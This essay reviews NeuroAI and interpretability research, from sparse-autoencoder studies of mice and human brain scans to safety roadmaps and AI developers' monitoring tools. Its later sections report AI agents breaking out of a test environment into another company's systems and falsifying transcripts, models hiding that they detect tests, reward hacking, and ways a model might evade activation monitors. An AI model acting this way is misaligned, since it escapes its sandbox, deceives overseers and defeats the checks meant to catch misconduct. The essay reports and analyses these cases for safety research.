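Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, put a sparse autoencoder inside POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from 256 mice. POYO+ takes in neural activity and infers what the animal was seeing or doing, the reverse of what a digital twin does. The autoencoder rewrote 64 activations near the end of the network as 192 features, with about 20 active at a time. Passing the activations through the autoencoder lowered POYO+'s accuracy at identifying the direction and speed of moving stripes from about 45 per cent to just over 40, still well above chance.

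Some features corresponded to particular directions of movement. Others distinguished recordings of two types of inhibitory neuron, SST and VIP cells. The features were more selective than the original activations, but not very selective. A typical feature responded to 16 of the 40 combinations of direction and speed, compared with 36 for a typical original unit.

The researchers checked their interpretations by switching features off. Removing those tuned to one direction mainly harmed the model's ability to recognise that direction. When they removed the SST features, the accuracy of a classifier that identified SST recordings fell from 0.73 to 0.56, but there was no significant effect on VIP recordings. But the researchers had chosen these features because they helped to identify SST recordings, so some loss was almost guaranteed. The direction features are not very surprising either,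 since POYO+ was trained to report direction.

The cell-type features are more interesting, because nobody had trained the model to identify cell types. Across eight autoencoders, the VIP features also had more negative weights for direction than the SST features, in line with earlier findings about VIP cells. But the recordings came from mice bred to have particular kinds of cell labelled, so the features might reflect some other difference between the recordings, such as the number of visible neurons or the signal quality. Freeman and colleagues kept each session entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, which prevents the classifier from recognising individual sessions but does not remove differences shared by all SST recordings. A better test would record both cell types at once in new mice. The ablations show only what POYO+ uses, which may differ from what the mouse's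 cortex uses.

### Sparse features and human brain scans

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, compared features directly with human brain scans. They trained autoencoders on every layer of six vision models and gave the models photographs that eight people had viewed in an fMRI scanner. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue measured as one point, they looked for the feature whose activity across the photographs was most similar to the voxel's.

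The best match had a similarity of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. The average voxel's best match was only 0.24, which corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variation in the voxel's response. This is higher than chance would produce, since with 9,000 photographs the best of several hundred thousand unrelated features would reach only about 0.05. The correspondence is still far from one-to-one, partly because the scans are noisy.

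Mao and colleagues inspected the five pictures that most activated each selected feature. Features that matched the brain's face area responded most to pictures of faces, and those that matched areas for bodies, scenes, words and food responded to the corresponding pictures. This is reassuring but expected, because a feature chosen for following the face area should respond to faces. The study used only existing scans and did not test a new prediction about the brain.

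In 2026 several groups extended the method to language. The most detailed study is *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026). It uses scans of eight people who each heard 200 sentences three times. For each voxel, a regression that sets most weights to zero chose a few features from about 32,000 candidates in the language model Gemma-2-2B. The researchers always included one more predictor, surprisal, which measures how improbable the words of a sentence were:

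surprisal = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(word | earlier words)

On average, 18 features per voxel predicted the responses about as well as all 2,304 of the model's original activations. Lepori and colleagues began with voxels that earlier work had already described. Surprisal alone predicted the voxels that respond to hard sentences, and adding the language model's features did not significantly improve the predictions. The features did improve predictions for voxels that respond to abstract or concrete meanings. For example, a feature for descriptions of places entered the regression for 156 of the 160 voxels that respond to abstract meanings, presumably with a negative weight. Recovering known results makes the method more credible.

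The researchers then found that voxels that respond reliably but fit neither description were tuned to content about people. This is the kind of new finding that neuroscientists hope to get from interpretability. However, all eight participants heard the same 200 sentences. If the sentences about people also shared something else, such as a narrative style, the same misleading feature could appear in every brain. New sentences that vary the two separately would settle the question. Two other datasets with different material supported the team's broader finding that surprisal explains responses in frontal language areas better than in temporal ones.

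Sparse features also make confounds easier to see. Two of the features that often predicted brain responses tracked the number of words or word fragments in a sentence. Feghhi and colleagues had found that sentence length was one of the simple explanations for earlier matches between brains and language models. An ordinary encoding model can contain this information without anyone noticing, but here it appeared as a separate feature that the researchers could label.

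Other groups are extending the approach to larger maps and newer models. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) relates language-model features to the layout of meaning across the cortex. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) trains autoencoders on three multimodal models and uses their features to predict activity in 1,000 brain regions. It selects 184 to 190 brain-aligned features per model and, when matching features across models, compares them with 30 random sets of the same size, which is a sensible control for chance matches. But the brain data are averages over four people, so features that matter in only one of them may disappear.

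### Testing a model's mechanism in the brain

A mechanism found in a model is still only a hypothesis about the brain. New recordings can be enough to test a claim about what a neuron or brain area responds to. Ding and colleagues made such recordings to test the two-part receptive fields, and Wang and colleagues made them to test orientation tuning. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to choose sentences that should strongly drive or suppress the human language areas, then confirmed the predictions in people whose scans they had not used to build the model. They used the model's ordinary activations, but researchers could test a sparse feature in the same way, by writing sentences that change the feature while keeping length and surprisal constant.

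Claims about how the brain produces a response are harder to test, because different circuits can respond identically to every image. Suppose a neuron fires equally for a bright bar and a dark bar. Let *a* be 3 for the bright bar and −3 for the dark one. One circuit could add the outputs of a cell that responds to bright bars and a cell that responds to dark bars:

max(0, *a*) + max(0, −*a*)

Another could double the bright cell's output and subtract a signal that rises above its resting level for bright bars and falls below it for dark ones:

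2 · max(0, *a*) − *a*

Both circuits respond to either bar with 3, so recording this neuron's responses to bars could not distinguish them. A twin trained on those responses might learn either circuit. Silencing the second input would distinguish them, because the first circuit would still respond to the bright bar with 3, while the second would respond with 6.

To answer this kind of question, researchers would have to intervene in the circuit itself and look for a specific predicted result, such as the doubled response in this example. Blanking out part of an image, as Ding and colleagues did, is not enough, because it changes what reaches the eye and leaves the circuit intact. Interventions on face-selective neurons, which Hu and colleagues cite, showed that the cells contribute to recognising faces but did not establish what they compute.

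## The argument from AI safety, and what laboratory practice shows

AI safety researchers would benefit from knowing how the brain produces responses that keep people from doing harm. Mineault and colleagues make this argument at length in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, an Amaranth Foundation roadmap published in November 2024 and revised in April 2025. They start by observing that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. People usually cope with situations unlike any they have met, explore without wrecking their surroundings, understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and cooperate. If these abilities come from the brain's structure and the way it learns, engineers who understood both might be able to build the same abilities into machines.

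Recent progress in AI has weakened the claim that language models cannot reason, but not this argument. A machine could be better at mathematics than any human and still lack whatever stops most people from cheating or hurting others.

### The roadmap's seven proposals

Mineault and colleagues sort safety problems into three categories from a 2018 DeepMind framework. Robustness means handling unexpected inputs safely, including deliberate attacks. Specification means pursuing what people intended, not just what they said. Assurance means that people can check whether the system is working as intended. For example, if someone tells a household robot to tidy up, a robust robot does not mistake the cat for a cushion in poor light, and a well-specified one does not hide the mess in a cupboard. Assurance would let an engineer find out that the robot was about to do either.

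Three of the seven proposals aim partly or wholly to simulate a mind, in the hope that the simulation would have all the safe properties of the original.

| Proposal | Aim | The roadmap's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Model sensory systems and copy what makes them robust | Robustness | Models are feasible in mice and monkeys, speculative in humans; the direct path from brain data to robust AI looks narrow |
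| Imitate whole animals or people, using recordings and behaviour | Simulation | Progress is likely; the safety benefit rests on assumptions that are hard to evaluate |
| Simulate brains in biophysical detail | Simulation | Perhaps the most direct path to human-like AI, but very difficult |
| Build formal models of human thinking | Simulation, assurance | A large possible payoff, with high costs in data, computing and software |
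| Train AI further on brain data | Specification, robustness | Promising for vision; researchers must first find tasks where brain data adds something to behaviour |
| Infer the brain's goals | Specification | An attractive way to specify what an AI should pursue, because goals do not depend on hardware |
| Use neuroscience's methods for interpretability | Assurance | One of the few ways in which neuroscience has already helped AI safety |

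In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons to think that simulating a whole human mind would be safer than other routes to general AI. People know how to reason about human minds, a simulation would inherit human values, and the enormous effort of scanning a brain would give everyone warning. Mineault and colleagues find a weakness in each reason. A mind that ran much faster than ours might be hard to reason about, inherited motives would include aggression, and coarse simulations might speed up work on better ones. They argue, however, that a simulation need only be safer than the alternatives.

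Cost is a more immediate obstacle. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate from published estimates that mapping a human brain by electron microscopy would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion. Most of that would pay people to correct the software's tracing of the neurons. Giving each neuron its own molecular label might remove this step, because software could then tell neighbouring cells apart. Mineault and colleagues think the cost of a human connectome could fall below $1 billion within ten years, though this depends on several methods that nobody has yet combined at that scale.

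Brain data for training AI has to compete with cheaper data on behaviour. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that a wide range of human behaviour conveys at most 10 bits of information a second. The best fMRI decoding in their survey reached 7 bits a second, and electrode recordings reached 13. If an hour in a scanner costs $500 and an hour of an online worker's time costs $20, a dollar buys about 50 bits from the scanner at 7 bits a second and 1,800 from the worker at 10. Brain data would therefore have to provide information that behaviour doesn't, such as whether a person is sincere. Mineault and colleagues also cite one attempt to improve language models with brain scans of people making moral decisions. The scans brought no benefit, possibly because there was too little data.

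### Copying goals, and Byrnes's proposal

Copying a brain's goals might work better in new situations than copying its behaviour. A machine that imitates careful drivers has nothing to imitate on a road unlike any they used, but a machine with the same aims could still work out what to do. Mineault and colleagues illustrate the stakes with Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. Many human drives weaken once they are satisfied. A reward with a set point behaves in the same way:

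*r* = −(*n* − *n*\*)²

Here *n* is the number of paperclips and *n*\* is the target. If the target is 100, the ninety-first paperclip raises the reward by 19, the hundredth raises it by 1, and the next one lowers it. This removes the incentive to make paperclips endlessly, but a machine could still use unlimited resources to become more certain that it had exactly 100. A safe goal would also have to limit side effects.

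Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has developed a more specific version of the proposal in essays published since 2022. He divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex and cerebellum and makes up about 96 per cent of the brain by volume, starts life with no useful knowledge and learns from experience. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for other people's approval, and trains the learning system by sending it rewards.

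If engineers build a general AI on this plan, they will have to write its equivalent of the steering system, and a poorly chosen reward could produce a capable machine with no concern for anyone. Byrnes therefore wants neuroscientists to work out how the steering system produces compassion and other social drives. This is hard because genes cannot specify in advance where in the cortex a child will store the idea of a disappointed friend. Byrnes suggests that the steering system has crude innate detectors, such as for faces or cries, and uses them to train predictors that monitor activity in the learning system. A predictor that first responds to the sight of a person in distress could later respond to the thought of one.

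This is a testable hypothesis about the brain, but few of the circuits are known in enough detail to copy. The division is also open to dispute. Zador and other NeuroAI researchers stress how much useful structure animals inherit, while Byrnes accepts that the cortex has an innate layout and claims only that its contents are learned. The hypothesis's relevance to AI depends on how engineers build AI systems. Today's language models first learn by predicting human text, so they pick up descriptions of human motives before anyone gives them a reward.

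### The objections

Humans are an odd model of safety, since people wage war, discriminate and deceive one another. Mineault and colleagues agree that a faithful copy would include these faults, and that copying an admirable person would not solve the problem, because the copy might behave differently in different circumstances. They propose copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and cooperation. This assumes the properties can be separated, but a person's ability to work out what others believe supports both kindness and manipulation. People also behave well partly because they depend on one another and no individual is vastly more powerful than everyone else. Neither condition would necessarily hold for an advanced AI, even one with human drives.

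Neuroscience may also be too slow. AI's computing power is growing much faster than the number of neurons researchers can record, and Mineault and colleagues do not expect recordings of every neuron in a mammal's brain in time to matter for AI safety. They answer that a sample may be enough, because neurons tend to vary together. In *C. elegans*, about 30 independent patterns, a tenth of the number of neurons, describe the activity that can be measured reliably. For mice, however, their estimates run from about 10,000 patterns to a million, so researchers have little idea how large a sample they would need. Extracting a general principle would require less data, so this objection applies less to the proposals about goals and cognition than to those that need a simulated brain.

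The third objection is that discoveries about the brain may make AI more capable before they make it safer. A method of learning from few examples, for instance, would be useful to anyone building AI. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer approaches that improve safety without drastically raising capability, yet they describe their own proposal for formal models of cognition as a way to design systems "qualitatively safer and more capable than those available today". Byrnes replies that neuroscientists should study the steering system first, because understanding the learning system would mostly help people build powerful AI. This is a reasonable priority, but research on the two is hard to keep separate, since the steering system's drives work by training the learning system.

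Recent brain research has contributed little to AI's capabilities, which suggests that this risk is modest. It also makes it less likely that brain research will contribute much to safety. The best reason to expect safety to be different is that AI companies have had strong incentives to find better learning methods on their own, and weaker ones to find out how a brain produces compassion.

### Why interpretability belongs under assurance

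The roadmap's interpretability proposal largely avoids these objections. It applies neuroscience methods to an AI system, so it needs no new brain recordings and does not require the AI to resemble a person. The proposal belongs under assurance because finding a dangerous tendency does not remove it. An engineer who detects that a model is about to cheat still has to block the action or retrain the model.

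Interpretability can add to ordinary testing, which shows only what a model did in the cases tried. A model that detects a test might behave well during it and badly afterwards. Examining its internals could reveal that it had detected the test, even if its answers gave no sign of this. Interpretability could also make AI more capable, for example by helping engineers find and repair faults, so the third objection applies to it too.

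### From the "biology" of a model to audits

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, is Anthropic's best-known attempt at a detailed mechanistic account. Lindsey and colleagues compared themselves to biologists, who study intricate systems produced by a simple process. They approximated part of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku with sparse features and traced how the features affected one another on a single prompt. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas led to features for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention follows the same logic as a stimulation experiment in neuroscience, and its result supports the claim that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. But the team reported that the method gave satisfying insight on only about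 a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Safety teams now use similar tools for narrower questions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the usual procedure for sparse autoencoders. Researchers find a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly, look for features active in it, such as distress or awareness of being tested, and then search other conversations for the same features. The volume of output is a problem. If a reply contains 500 word fragments and 50 features are active at each one, someone has 25,000 activations to examine, many of them about grammar.

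One experiment reduced this to 50 by averaging the model's activity over the whole reply before training the autoencoder. In one test, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a reply 77 per cent of the time. When it had to use the features to pick the right reply out of ten, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with averaged features and 95 per cent with ordinary ones. Averaging therefore makes it easier to find out what kind of thing happened in a reply, but loses some of the detail of what the model wrote.

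A newer tool puts the model's activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of activations *h* into a short text. The second sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activations as *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for reducing the error:

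‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

This works like a sparse autoencoder, but with a written description in place of the short list of features. The team used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and the agents with the tool did better than the baselines.

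The training does not directly reward true explanations. Suppose the activations encode that the user is a nurse, and the text describes "a nurse who is worried about an exam". If the second model ignores the invented worry, the second model's error stays the same, so training does nothing to remove the false detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods, as earlier work on sparse autoencoders suggests researchers should.

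### Anthropic's change of aims

In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) why Anthropic's interpretability team had made such tools its priority. The team had long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text has been more tractable. The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also considers improving, testing and deploying monitors that inspect a model's activations directly to be increasingly urgent.

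One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate misconduct by models, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and a partial answer is often useful to them.

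A good monitor may still be a poor primary defence if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a model takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the rest. It raises about 10,000 false alarms along with 90 real ones, and misses ten harmful actions. Such a monitor is more useful as a second check. If one monitor misses 20 per cent of harmful actions and another misses 30 per cent, and their failures are unrelated, only 6 per cent get past both. Their failures may well be related, however, because an unusual plan could escape both.

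This is a smaller ambition than the one Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described in a 2025 essay. He hoped that interpretability would greatly improve developers' ability to "set bounds on the range of possible errors". Setting such bounds requires fairly complete knowledge of what the model can do, because they have to cover behaviour that nobody has seen, whereas a monitor can be useful without covering everything. Barez and colleagues warn that partial understanding can create false confidence, which would be a particular danger if a company treated a lack of alerts from a monitor as evidence that its model was safe.

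### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a dissenting view

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems on the way to safe general AI. The team now chooses problems that suit its skills and measures its progress on tasks that stand in for the real problem. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. That model often detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this detection, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The researchers had learned something important about their tests without knowing the whole mechanism.

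OpenAI's practice is harder to compare, because it has published no similar statement of its interpretability team's aims. Its researchers do use these methods, and in 2025 they reported finding sparse features that helped to explain why narrow training on bad advice made a model misbehave more widely. For monitoring, the company has put more emphasis on models' written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its current reasoning monitor at the time, but it reported that the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in (quoted in Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

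METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the incident using about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. Henry points out that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions interpretability. The investigators could not query the main model, so they could not have examined its activity in new tests. Current tools might not have helped much, since the DeepMind team wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long periods in complicated environments.

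The incident did prompt work on internal monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. The company built probes that detect the signal as the model works. The probes can be useful even if the signal does not cause the cheating, as long as it reliably accompanies cheating in new situations. However, a model trained to avoid setting off the probes might continue to cheat without producing the signal.

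Some researchers think the larger companies have given up on full understanding too soon. Cammarata, who worked on the curve detectors and is now at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. After Cammarata made ordinary changes to the design of InceptionV1, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of the responses examined had one main function. Many apparently unrelated responses turned out to be extensions of an earlier one. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

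If this holds up, researchers may be able to study networks directly and rely less on sparse autoencoders. But the essay presents a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job.

### What partial readouts offer NeuroAI

Neuroscientists already build useful tools that explain very little. A brain-computer interface records a paralysed person's neural activity and translates it into speech or the movement of a cursor. It depends on a reliable relation between activity and intention, which its designers can find without knowing how the brain forms the intention. Some new tools for language models are similar in form. The Jacobian lens uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. It gets each map by averaging, over many positions in text, how small changes in activity would affect later processing. Ayonrinde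 and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, made the readouts more reliable mainly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor results.

The comparison with brain-computer interfaces has an important limit, because a person using one wants it to work, can see its mistakes, and can tell the engineers what they meant to do. With a safety monitor, nobody can be sure what the model intended, and the model may have learned to conceal it. Engineers can train a monitor on models in which they have deliberately planted a bad habit, but habits that arise by accident may look different inside the network.

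Partial readouts still work well for some parts of NeuroAI, including assurance, where the aim is to catch a problem, and medicine, where a device can help a patient before anyone understands the circuit. They also set a more realistic standard for exchanging methods between the two fields, because researchers can test a decoder on new data without first agreeing on what would count as a complete explanation.

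They help much less with the plan to improve AI by borrowing from the brain. The roadmap's first proposal depends on finding out how a digital twin achieves its robustness, and Anthropic's team found that kind of reverse engineering difficult even with access to every unit and weight in Claude. A twin is far smaller than Claude, and engineers might need only one principle from it, so the plan could still succeed. Byrnes's proposal also needs more than a readout, because a decoder could show when a person feels compassion without showing what reward would produce compassion in a machine.
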